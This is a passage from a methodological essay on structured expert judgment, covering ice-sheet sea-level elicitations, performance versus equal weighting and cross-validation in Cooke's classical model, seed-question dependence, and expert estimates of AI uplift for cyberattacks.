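The next study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), avoided several of these problems. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues held two workshops in early 2018, with 13 experts in Washington and 9 near London. They chose people who had recently published on ice sheets and sought a balance of age, gender and specialism.

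The experts considered two temperature paths, which levelled off in 2100 at 2°C and 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, so they didn't have to guess how much carbon dioxide people would emit or how strongly the climate would respond. For each path and each ice sheet, they estimated how much snowfall, surface runoff and discharge would change sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They gave cumulative amounts, so the analysts no longer had to assume a linear trend. The analysts also spread the probability evenly between quantiles, as the classical model normally does, instead of fitting lognormal curves. They still calculated the total sea level change from its parts.

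Adding the parts requires knowing whether extremes tend to occur together. Discharge and runoff each have a 5% chance of exceeding their 95% quantiles. If they are independent, the chance that both do is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If an extreme in one brings a 40% chance of an extreme in the other, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, eight times as high. The researchers asked the experts for this conditional probability, called tail dependence, as well as the version from the nuclear panels, which uses medians instead of 95% quantiles.

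The experts' answers about dependence raised the 95% quantile for 5°C in 2300 to 966 cm, from the 823 cm it would be if the ice sheets were independent. Adding the three ice sheets' separate 95% quantiles would give 1,208 cm, which would be correct only if all three always reached their extremes together. No seed question tested these judgements, though they mostly affect the upper tail, which planners care about most. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024) has since reworked the 5°C estimates with a new model of dependence.

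### Who kept their weight

There were 16 seed questions. According to the briefing note for the experts, seed questions should preferably concern measurements due soon, but could also involve unfamiliar combinations of past data. Its example, from the earlier study, was the average gain or loss of ice across Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009–10, in kilograms per square metre.

In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues list scores for 20 experts. They left out two others, one who interpreted the three processes differently from the questionnaire and one who misread the baseline. The calibration scores ranged from 0.52 down to about 1 in 70 million. Eight experts, six from the American workshop and two from the European one, scored above the cut-off of 0.01. Two of the eight together received 58% of the weight.

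An optimised cut-off would have left only those two experts. The researchers chose 0.01 instead, so that the pool would represent both workshops. They lost little by doing so:

| Pool | Calibration | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, optimised cut-off | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Eight experts, cut-off of 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Equal weights | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The equally weighted pool was also acceptably calibrated, though less precise, so the seed results gave no strong reason to abandon it. As in the nuclear study, the analysts scored the pools on the same seeds they had used to set the weights.

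The scores also did not reveal a serious misunderstanding of the question. Some of the ice in West Antarctica lies below sea level and already displaces water, so losing it raises the sea by less than its full volume. During the second workshop, the organisers realised that some experts might have counted the full volume, and four of the 22 said that they had. One of the four had a high calibration score and a large weight, and the researchers used an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's figures.

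### What the weights did to the projections

The published projections used the eight weighted experts. They give the ice sheets' contribution to sea level since 2000 in centimetres, as a median with a 90% range:

| Year | 2°C path | 5°C path |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 (1 to 27) | 12 (1 to 38) |
| 2100 | 26 (3 to 81) | 51 (7 to 178) |
| 2200 | 72 (5 to 231) | 130 (5 to 750) |
| 2300 | 120 (0 to 426) | 225 (14 to 988) |

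The ranges have long upper tails. For 5°C of warming, there is a 17% chance of more than 2.5 metres by 2200 and a 5% chance of more than 7.5 metres. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report in 2013 gave only the range between the 17% and 83% quantiles, which leaves out the upper tail.

Bamber and colleagues then added the contributions from the expansion of warming water, smaller glaciers and water stored on land. The median total rise by 2100 was 69 cm (36 to 126) for 2°C of warming and 111 cm (62 to 238) for 5°C. They concluded that coastal planners should consider a rise of more than 2 metres this century.

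The supplement allows two comparisons between performance weights and equal weights. The first two columns of results below cover the eight experts and use their answers about dependence. The last two compare the optimised pool of two experts with an equally weighted pool of all 20, treating the processes as independent. All figures leave out the baseline rate of 0.76 mm a year that the published projections include.

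| Path and year | Eight experts, performance weights | Eight experts, equal weights | Two experts, optimised weights | All 20 experts, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C, 2050 | 6 (−3 to 23) | 5 (−3 to 25) | 8 (−2 to 19) | 9 (−2 to 24) |
| 2°C, 2100 | 18 (−5 to 73) | 17 (−5 to 75) | 24 (−3 to 64) | 31 (−2 to 78) |
| 2°C, 2200 | 57 (−10 to 216) | 61 (−6 to 225) | 78 (−12 to 199) | 100 (3 to 229) |
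| 2°C, 2300 | 97 (−22 to 403) | 105 (−13 to 448) | 133 (−25 to 355) | 193 (7 to 437) |
| 5°C, 2050 | 8 (−3 to 34) | 7 (−2 to 41) | 13 (−2 to 31) | 15 (0 to 36) |
| 5°C, 2100 | 43 (−1 to 170) | 46 (−1 to 179) | 51 (1 to 130) | 81 (12 to 177) |
| 5°C, 2200 | 115 (−10 to 735) | 129 (−6 to 844) | 139 (2 to 482) | 267 (34 to 672) |
| 5°C, 2300 | 202 (−9 to 966) | 214 (−3 to 1,070) | 250 (19 to 663) | 414 (72 to 936) |

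Excluding 12 of the 20 experts changed the projections much more than the choice of weights for the remaining eight, which made little difference. For 5°C in 2100, the median is 81 cm with all 20 experts and 51 cm with the two who did best on the seed questions.

The means can be compared across the whole table because the mean of a sum is the same whether or not its parts are independent. For 5°C in 2100, the equally weighted mean was 86 cm for all 20 experts and 63 cm for the eight who were retained, so the 12 excluded experts must have averaged about 1 metre.

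In a pilot study with some of the 2012 experts, performance weighting had also lowered the projection. For 3°C of warming by 2100, equal weights gave a median of 58 cm (24 to 112), while optimised weights, which again kept only two experts, gave 31 cm (7 to 72). In both cases, the experts who did badly on the seed questions tended to expect more ice loss.

### Seeds from last year and targets from 2300

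Experts who do well on seed questions about recent snowfall and melting may not be better at predicting what an ice sheet will do in a much warmer world. For example, a question about Iceland's ice caps in 2009–10 doesn't test whether an expert is right about the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs. The highest projections depend on thresholds that the ice sheets have not crossed during the satellite era. For 5°C in 2100, West Antarctica contributes 27 of the 67 cm in the mean projection, but 95 of the 194 cm in the highest tenth of outcomes.

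Bamber and colleagues compare performance weighting to weighting climate models by how well they reproduce twentieth-century temperatures. The comparison is good, but both methods have the same weakness. A model can reproduce those temperatures and still lack a process that becomes important only in the following century.

There is still a reasonable argument for using the scores. Some experts gave ranges that were much too narrow even for quantities in their own field that they could have known a fair amount about, so it would be odd to trust their ranges for 2300. Experts who are overconfident about some quantities probably tend to be overconfident about others, and 16 seed questions are enough to reveal severe overconfidence.

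However, this argument only supports widening the ranges of overconfident experts, not moving their medians. An expert who is too sure that the ice sheets will add a metre may still be right that a metre is more likely than half a metre. The classical model can't correct the range alone, because giving an expert less weight reduces the influence of both the range and the median. The drop from 81 to 51 cm therefore needs the stronger assumption that experts who are well calibrated about recent ice also have better central estimates for 2100. The seed scores are at best weak evidence for this assumption.

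Two other checks in the study are reassuring but not conclusive. Dropping any one expert or seed question barely changed the pool's scores. The two workshops also gave similar results when the researchers optimised their weights separately, with medians for 5°C in 2100 of 48 cm from the American experts and 42 cm from the European ones. But all the experts had read much the same literature. According to the 2019 paper, new research on ice cliffs and past warm periods may have helped push estimates up since 2012. An error in that research would therefore affect both groups' estimates.

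A better test would include seed questions with different horizons. The experts could estimate ice loss over the next one, five and ten years, and analysts could check whether those who did well at one year also did well at ten. A low correlation would be a good reason to stop relying on one-year seed questions, though a high one would not prove that the skill extends to 2100.

### How the IPCC used the elicitation

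The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, used the elicitation and a model that included the collapse of ice cliffs for a set of low-confidence sea-level projections. It left the elicitation out of its main projections, which included only processes that scientists could model with at least medium confidence.

*Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports a main projection for sea level rise by 2100 of 44 cm (32 to 61) with low emissions and 68 cm (55 to 90) with fairly high emissions. The ranges cover at least the middle 66% of the probability. The low-confidence projection for very high emissions has an 83rd percentile of 161 cm. The elicitation's 83rd percentile for the 5°C path was 174 cm, measured from a slightly earlier starting date.

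Using the experts' judgements in a separate low-confidence projection seems sensible. Someone building a beach car park can use the main projection, and someone siting a nuclear plant can look at the low-confidence one. The judgements were not included alongside the models in the main projection, despite the experts' good scores on 16 seed questions. The low-confidence label reflects how poorly scientists understand the ice-sheet processes, and performance weighting couldn't change that.

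Observations from 2025 and 2026 can't do much to confirm or refute the projections. The medians for the two paths differ by only 2 cm in 2050, and both 90% ranges begin at 1 cm. Even 50 years of perfect measurements might not distinguish between the paths, let alone show whether the upper tail for 2200 is right. The real climate will also probably follow neither path exactly. New data could still help narrow down the causes, especially surface melting in Greenland and unstable ice flow in West Antarctica, which Bamber (2022) found account for most of the experts' uncertainty about this century. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran the 2019 study with language models in place of the experts and gave the models later observations, but nobody can yet check those answers against what happens in 2100 either.

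### Economic growth to 2300

Economists face the same gap in time when they estimate the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Some of that harm will occur centuries from now, so its value depends partly on how rich people will be then. According to Colson and Cooke, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended in 2017 that the classical model be used for work on the social cost of carbon.

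Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, then used the method to survey ten specialists in economic growth. They answered seed questions about economic quantities with known values and gave quantiles for income per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The researchers then took simulated futures from a statistical model fitted to more than a century of national data and gave more weight to those that agreed with the experts.

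Small disagreements about annual growth rates lead to large disagreements about income in 2300. Income per person in 2300 will be about 16 times its 2020 level if it grows by 1% a year, and about 256 times if it grows by 2%. An economist whose median growth rate is one percentage point too high could give good answers about the next few years and still overestimate income in 2300 by a factor of about 16.

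The effect on the social cost of carbon is smaller than this suggests. A richer world has more to lose from climate change, but economists usually also discount its losses more heavily, because a given sum matters less to rich people. A standard formula for the discount rate is

*r* = ρ + η*g*,

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Faster growth raises both the damage and the discount rate, and the two effects partly cancel. An error in the experts' weights would therefore distort the income projections much more than the final cost.

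Economists can also write seed questions with long horizons more easily than glaciologists can. National income estimates go back to the nineteenth century for many countries, so an analyst could ask how much income per person grew in Portugal or Chile between 1870 and 1970. Most growth specialists would not know the figure, and their ranges would have to allow for wars, depressions and new technologies. Such questions would test judgement over a century instead of a year or two, though they would not test judgement about unprecedented causes of growth or collapse.

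## Tests of weighted against equal averaging in the Delft database

Analysts can rarely check whether performance weighting improved the answers to the target questions, so nearly all tests of the method use seed questions, whose answers are known. Researchers set the weights using experts' performance on seed questions, then score the weighted average on the same questions or on other seed questions from the same study.

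The Dutch property panel is a rare exception because its 15 targets, the rents of buildings that the investment firm managed, became known a year later. On the 16 seeds, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.33 and the equally weighted pool 0.06. On all 31 quantities, Cooke and Goossens report scores of 0.82 and 0.005, respectively.

This is encouraging for performance weighting, but it isn't a clean test because the 31 quantities include the original seeds. The calibration test is also stricter with more questions, which explains part of the drop for equal weights. The equally weighted pool's medians were also slightly closer to the true rents on the seeds.

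### Forty-five panels scored on their own seeds

By 2008, the Delft database held 45 panels, with 521 experts and about 67,000 individual distributions. Cooke and Goossens scored the performance-weighted pool, the equally weighted pool and the best single expert on each panel's seed questions, and ranked them by the product of calibration and information.

The performance-weighted pool beat both the equal-weighted pool and the best expert in 27 panels. In 15 others, the best expert received all the weight, so the pool was identical to that expert. The best expert beat the pool in two panels, and equal weighting beat it in one, which estimated the toxicity of ammonia.

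Equal weighting comes much closer to performance weighting if calibration is the only criterion. According to the published scores, the performance-weighted pool was better calibrated in 30 panels, the equally weighted pool in 10, and the two tied in 5. The equally weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.05 or less in seven panels, and the performance-weighted pool in one. Performance weighting had a more consistent advantage in information, scoring higher in 42 of the 45 panels. An analyst who used equal weights would usually have got ranges that were acceptably calibrated but wider than necessary, and occasionally ones that were poorly calibrated.

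But all these scores favour performance weighting, because the analysts used the same seeds to choose the weights and to judge the result. Suppose a panel has ten experts who are all perfectly calibrated and whose scores are independent. On ten seeds, each has a 26% chance of a calibration score of 0.68 or more, so there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will score that high. The analyst would give the luckiest experts most of the weight. But on ten new questions, they would each score about 0.44 on average, the same as the others. Equal weighting doesn't select anyone, so luck can't inflate its score in this way.

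Optimising the cut-off on the same seed questions adds to the problem. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to set them up. They add that if differences in experts' performance did not persist beyond the seed questions, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting.

### Leaving out one seed at a time

The obvious remedy is cross-validation: setting the weights on some of the seeds and scoring the pool on the rest. In his 2008 comment on the classical model, Robert Clemen left out one seed at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and used the resulting pool to predict the omitted seed. In the studies he tested, performance weighting no longer reliably beat equal weighting.

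Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight on that question. Suppose Experts D and E are equally informative, and each has two of the ten true answers above their 95% quantile, but on different questions. The other eight are split evenly around each expert's median. With all ten seeds, D and E get equal weights. If the analyst leaves out a question that D missed, D has one miss in nine and a calibration score of 0.71, while E has two misses in nine and scores 0.25. D gets 74% of the weight on a question that D got wrong and E got right.

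The example overstates the bias because it assumes that the two experts end with equal scores. In another panel, luck might give D four misses and E none, and leaving out one of D's misses would still put most of the weight on E. If the seeds are independent, the answer left out is unrelated to the others, so over many panels the two effects cancel out for any score that adds up across questions. The calibration score doesn't add up this way, so Cooke's objection has some force, but not enough to dismiss Clemen's result.

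### How a split works

Later researchers left out several seeds at once. They used a training set of seeds to determine the weights and scored the pools on the remaining seeds, the test set. *The Effect of the Number of Seed Variables on the Performance of Cooke's Classical Model* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014) used every possible split, which means 1,022 splits for ten seeds.

Experts A and C from the earlier example show how much the choice of split can matter. Their information scores are 0.5 and 1.2, which for simplicity stay the same here, and there is no cut-off. The counts are the numbers of true answers in each expert's four bins:

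| Seeds in the test set | A's training counts | C's training counts | A's weight | C's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 52% | 48% |
| One that only C missed and one that neither missed | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 29% | 71% |
| The two that only A missed | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 59% | 41% |

For each split, the researcher pools the experts' distributions on the two test questions and counts how many true answers fall in each of the pool's bins. If both answers are inside the pool's 90% ranges, one on each side of the median, the calibration score is 0.94. If one is outside, the score is 0.19, and if both are above the 95% quantile, it is 0.007. The researcher multiplies the score by the pool's information score, does the same for equal weights, and averages the results over all splits.

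A split that trains on one or two seeds is a poor test of performance weighting, because nobody would choose experts on so little evidence. In their 2017 paper *Cross validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke therefore proposed using only the splits that train on 80% of the seeds. With ten seeds, there are 45 such splits, each with eight training questions and two test questions.

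Some of the early disagreement also came from software. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, compares Lin and Cheng's 2008 results with the published scores from the Delft database. He could not identify 6 of their 28 studies. For a study of movable flood barriers, they gave performance weighting a combined score of 0.06, while the published score was 0.54. The score for equal weighting was 0.13 in both. Cooke admits that some of the published values came from an old program that handled very low calibration scores badly, but this doesn't explain most of the differences.

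He also found that the program used by Flandoli and colleagues in 2011 optimised the weights incorrectly. Correcting this did not always help performance weighting. For a panel on Vesuvius with 16 seeds, Flandoli and colleagues had found performance weighting narrowly ahead of equal weighting, at 0.377 against 0.365. Eggstaff's program, which its authors had checked against the standard software, put it well behind, at 0.231 against 0.380. Those figures come from training on only eight seeds, which is probably too few.

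### Results on the later studies

Colson and Cooke applied their 80% rule to 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the studies on the seeds that set the weights, and in 26 on the test questions. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be less than one in a thousand.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies with 516 experts. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 42 of the studies, and its score was typically 1.63 times that of equal weighting (the geometric mean across all 49). It helped most when the panel had an outstanding expert, with a typical ratio of 2.1 in studies whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.5 and 1.2 in the others.

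However, the performance-weighted pools were less well calibrated on the test questions, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. They still did better overall because they were more informative.

A test set of two questions can't detect moderate overconfidence very well. On such tests, a perfectly calibrated pool would have an average calibration score of about 0.56. A pool whose 90% ranges miss three answers in ten, with the misses spread evenly above and below, would average 0.40. It would still outscore the calibrated pool if its information score were 41% higher, even though its ranges miss three times as often as they should. Calibration scores also vary much less than usual on two questions, so information counts for more than the method's designers intended.

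An average of 0.43 is roughly what a pool would get on two-question tests if a quarter of the true answers fell outside its 90% ranges. The comparison is rough because studies with more seeds had larger test sets and a pool can also lose points by being consistently too high or too low. Even so, the 42 wins are better evidence that performance weighting balances accuracy and precision well than that its 90% ranges contain the true answer 90% of the time.

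Cross-validation doesn't test the particular weights that a study ends up using. The 2018 ice-sheet panel had 16 seeds, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 for training. Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one of these 560 training sets. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from zero to one, depending on which three seeds the researchers left out. Cooke and colleagues say the results support the method of weighting but not any specific set of weights.

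### Better best guesses

The classical model does not reward experts for giving medians close to the truth, so any improvement in the medians is a side benefit. Cooke and colleagues measured it against the simplest possible forecast, the plain average of the experts' medians:

| Forecast | Improvement over the plain average of medians |
|---|---|
| Median of the equally weighted pool | 29% |
| Performance-weighted average of the experts' medians | 43% |
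| Median of the performance-weighted pool | 58% |

An improvement of 43% here means that the plain average was typically 1.43 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted average, so performance weighting cut the error by about 30%.

The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, since both forecasts are medians of pooled distributions. The equally weighted pool's median was about 1.22 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted pool's. About half of the headline improvement of 58% therefore comes from averaging distributions instead of medians, which needs no seed questions. Cooke and colleagues do not describe splitting the questions into training and test sets for this comparison, so the performance-weighted figures probably benefit from using the same seeds both to set the weights and to test them.

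### Whether the best experts were just lucky

Experts might score differently only because some had a good day or happened to get questions that suited them. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis. If it were true, weighting experts by their scores would be pointless.

To test it, they took the real experts' answers to each seed question in a panel and dealt them out at random among the same number of imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times per panel and scored the imaginary experts each time. If some experts are more skilled than others, shuffling should spread that skill around and make the imaginary experts' scores more alike than the real ones. If the differences were luck, the real panel's scores should look like those from any shuffle.

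The real experts' average calibration score was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 of the 49 studies and above their 95% quantile in 20, compared with about 24 and 2 expected by chance. Shuffling can change the average because the calibration score depends on each expert's whole set of answers, so spreading one expert's many misses across the panel can lower several otherwise good scores. Panels with more seed questions tended to differ more from their shuffled versions.

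The result is strong evidence that some experts in a panel answer the seeds consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues also argue that equal weighting assumes the random expert hypothesis, so rejecting the hypothesis means rejecting equal weighting. But an analyst who believes that experts differ can still reasonably weight them equally, because ten questions may be too few to tell who is better, or because averaging many opinions cancels out errors.

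The shuffling test also can't distinguish lasting skill from one lucky view that affected many answers. Suppose half of a panel is optimistic about the economy and the seeds all come from a boom year. The optimists will do well on most seeds, and shuffling will mix their good answers with the other experts' worse ones. The test would then reject the random expert hypothesis, even though the optimists might have done badly a year later.

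### Two Australian comparisons

Researchers at the University of Melbourne, who usually work with the IDEA protocol and equal weights, have also compared weighted and equal averaging. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) used 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. The team had randomly assigned 58 experts to eight groups, which let them check whether a weighting method worked consistently across groups.

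Averaging the experts' quantiles did worst, with a median combined score of 0.14 across the groups. Equally weighted distributions scored 0.41, and optimised performance weights showed some sign of improving on this. Hemming and colleagues concluded that performance weighting can help but that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will. They see its main value in showing which pool best represents the uncertainty, even if that is the equally weighted one.

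The second study concerned how many aircraft of a new type the Australian military would lose. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues report in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability. Application and evidence for structured elicitation protocols* that the typical expert's 90% ranges contained 36% of the true answers in the first round. The equally weighted pool's ranges contained 93%, and its combined score was 0.41, while no individual scored above 0.10.

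Performance weighting raised the combined score to between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the version. The gain came mainly from narrower ranges, and the best estimates hardly improved. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several experts, and performance weighting added less. Seed questions can also easily go wrong. In this study, 11 of the 20 experts who completed both rounds had looked up or already knew at least one answer, so the researchers had to leave them out of the analysis and calculate weights for the other nine.

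Both Australian studies scored the pools on the seeds that had set the weights, so they add independent researchers but not an out-of-sample test.

### One drought and ten wheat harvests

All the tests so far treat the seeds as independent pieces of evidence. Calleo examines what happens when they are not.

Suppose ten seed questions are about last year's wheat yields in ten neighbouring counties. An expert gives a reasonable range for each, but there was a drought. Two yields fall below the expert's 5% quantiles, seven fall between the 5% quantile and the median, and one is above the median. The expert was surprised by only one thing, the drought, but the calibration score counts it almost as if it were ten separate surprises. The resulting score of 0.03 therefore looks like clear evidence of a bad expert.

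In the most extreme case, the ten answers always fall in the same bin, and an expert whose probabilities are exactly right would never score above about 0.001.

Real seeds often have this problem because analysts choose them for their relevance. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight world regions in 2016. A global rise in terrorism that year could have put many of the answers above the experts' medians at once.

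More seeds make the problem worse. In one of Calleo's simulations with fairly strong dependence, 14% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with 10 seeds, 39% with 30, and 68% with 100. The figure should have been about 5% in each case.

Dependence also hurts some good experts more than others. An expert who knows that a drought is under way will already have lowered their ranges, so the answers that remain uncertain have less in common. A generalist who honestly gives wide ranges lacks this protection. In another simulation, 25% of well-calibrated generalists scored below 0.05. The classical model therefore tends to favour the better-informed expert for a reason unrelated to calibration, although an analyst might find that acceptable.

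### How many seeds a set is worth

Calleo's remedy is to work out the effective number of seeds, the number of independent questions that would carry as much evidence as the actual set. If δ measures how much the dependence inflates the random variation in the bin counts, then

*N*(effective) = *N*/δ,

and the simplest corrected calibration score is

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ *T*/δ).

When the seed questions are independent, δ is 1 and the score does not change. If the ten wheat harvests provided as much evidence as five independent questions, δ would be 2 and the expert's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.22.

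There is a limit to how much evidence an analyst can get by adding related seeds. Suppose the correlation between every pair of seeds is at least ρ. (This is the correlation between the positions of the true answers within the expert's distributions, on a normal scale.) With the usual three quantiles, Calleo shows that

δ ≥ 1 + 0.271 × (*N* − 1) × ρ.

*N*/δ cannot exceed 1/(0.271ρ), or about 3.7/ρ, however large *N* is. If ρ is 0.25, ten seeds are worth at most 6 independent ones, 50 are worth at most 12, and no number of seeds is worth more than 15. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is about 7.

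Calleo estimated the effective number for three real studies by assuming that seeds are more closely related if they share a region, a period or a type of quantity:

| Study | Seeds | Effective number | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

No panel performed well as a whole even after the correction. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every seed question scored below 0.001 before the correction, and the highest score among them afterward was only 0.047. In the oil study, the leading expert's score rose from 0.011 to 0.107, from poor to acceptable, and a second expert's weight rose from zero to 16.5% of the total.

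Analysts had already made rough adjustments of this kind. The dike panel had 47 seeds, but many came from repeated measurements at the same stations, so Cooke and Goossens counted the 47 as 10 when comparing its experts with those in other studies. In the early space debris study, the analysts chose the effective number that made the pool score best, a practice that Delft later abandoned. The simple correction uses the same calculation as the "power" setting that Aspinall lowered on Montserrat to make the weights less extreme. Calleo gives analysts a way to estimate the setting from the data instead of choosing it to get the result they prefer.

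Calleo also rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies, a set that partly overlaps with the 45 panels of 2008. With the usual method, 75% of them scored below 0.05. If δ were 2 in every study, the share would drop to 53%. Most experts in the database would still look poorly calibrated, but the evidence against many of them would be much weaker. The correction affected the weights less. With δ at 2, the expert with the most weight changed in only 9% of the studies.

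No correction can distinguish a shared surprise from a shared mistake using only one set of answers. The dry deposition experts, as a group, underestimated nearly all of the measured velocities. They may have misunderstood how quickly particles settle, or the experiments may have had something unusual in common. Historical data on how the quantities vary together could help determine which explanation is right.

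Dependence also weakens the cross-validation results. If a drought affects all ten harvests, any split of them leaves its effects in both the training set and the test set. An expert who happened to expect a bad year will do well on both. Calleo recommends keeping all the questions about one region or year on the same side of the split. The wins in 42 of 49 studies come from splits that did not do this, and some of them might disappear under the stricter test.

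### All the weight on one expert

A common complaint about the classical model is that it gives weight to only one or two experts on a panel. Calleo's simulations suggest that the complaint is justified and that the optimised cut-off causes this.

He simulated two panels of eight experts who answered 20 seed questions, then tested the pools on 40 new questions. In one panel, half of the experts were poorly calibrated. In the other, six were well calibrated and two had mild faults. The test used a standard quantile score, which penalises each quantile according to its distance from the truth. For a 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for being one unit too low and 0.05 for being one unit too high.

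The results below use the ordinary calibration score. Equal weighting would score 1, and lower is better:

| Panel | Dependence between seeds | Optimised cut-off | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half poorly calibrated | None | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Half poorly calibrated | Strong | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Mostly well calibrated | None | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| Mostly well calibrated | Strong | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Weights without a cut-off reduced the penalty by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. Optimised weights reduced it by 5% at most, and in one case did slightly worse than equal weights.

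The likely reason is that optimised weights lose most of the benefit of averaging. They make the pool depend mostly on one expert, who may have ranked first partly by luck. The effective number of experts in a pool is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, so four equal weights give 4, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.2. The pools averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 effective experts with the optimised cut-off, and between 2.8 and 4.4 without it.

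Such a choice can be unstable, as the property panel shows. Cooke and Goossens removed its 16 seeds one at a time, and 8 of the removals changed the pool substantially. Some removals pushed portfolio manager 2's calibration score below manager 3's, which allowed manager 3 into the pool.

Correcting for dependence did not improve the simulated forecasts. With strong dependence and no cut-off, the corrected scores gave results of 0.86 and 0.83 for the two panels, slightly worse than with the ordinary scores. The ordinary method exaggerates the evidence against every expert, but the experts it penalised most were usually the bad ones, so the exaggeration did little harm.

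The results from real panels seem to show the opposite. In the 49 studies, performance weighting's typical advantage on the test questions was 2.0 when one expert received all the weight and 1.4 when several shared it. But the panels where one expert received all the weight may have had an unusually good expert, and the combined score rewards narrow ranges generously when there are only a few test questions. Calleo's quantile score does not have that weakness, though his experts were simulated and the size of the benefit depends on how he designed them.

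The panel data are public, so researchers could settle much of this without asking experts anything new. They could rerun the real studies with related seeds kept together, with and without the optimised cut-off, and report both the combined score and how often the pools' 90% ranges contained the truth. Until someone does, weights with no cut-off, or with a low one like Aspinall's, look safer than giving all the weight to the expert who did best on ten questions.

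## Human and language-model estimates of AI-enabled cyberattack risk

Risk analysts have begun to ask expert panels how much AI helps criminals. The most developed work is on cyberattacks, by SaferAI, a research organisation focused on AI risk management. Its studies follow the IDEA protocol, in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. None of the studies weights the experts by performance.

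Companies that build AI models mostly test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known solutions. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, but not how much harm somebody could do with it. Estimating that requires knowing the model's uplift, which is how much access to the model increases an attacker's chance of success or the scale of harm. Uplift is hard to measure in real crime because attackers don't publish their failures, so the researchers asked experts to estimate it from benchmark results.

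### Five puzzles and one step of an attack

The first study was a pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. It covered the step of an attack on a large company in which a criminal group develops and deploys malicious software. It used the benchmark Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest puzzle its language model could solve.

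The experts were told that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had estimated for another study. They were adjusting a forecast rather than a measured rate, so any error in it would probably carry over into their answers.

The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two, who later confirmed that they had misread what they were asked. The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve even the hardest puzzles. The second range soon became more relevant. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half later that year.

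The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the individual answers of the five who gave estimates for both the easiest puzzle and the second-hardest:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest puzzle, after discussion | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| Second-hardest puzzle, before discussion | 55%, 40%, 60% | 35%, 32% |
| Second-hardest puzzle, after discussion | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

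Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but left the groups about 25 percentage points apart. Someone who saw only one group would have thought the experts largely agreed. The plain average for the second-hardest puzzle is 48%, a figure nobody believed.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that puzzles are isolated and tidy while real operations are messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The groups disagree about what benchmark results mean outside the benchmark, and Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of the same kind won't resolve this.

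The format may also have pushed the estimates up. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their answer each time. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle, including five for discussion. They gave single probabilities without ranges, so the classical model could not have scored them even if there had been seed questions.

### From one step to a year's losses

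Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend the approach from one step to a whole attack. For each type of attack, the expected loss in a year is

loss = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of criminal groups, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a successful attempt. The chance *P* is itself a product of the chances of getting through each step, given success in the steps before.

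Small changes compound in a model like this. If AI raises the chance of success at each of six steps by a tenth, say from 60% to 66%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises by 77%.

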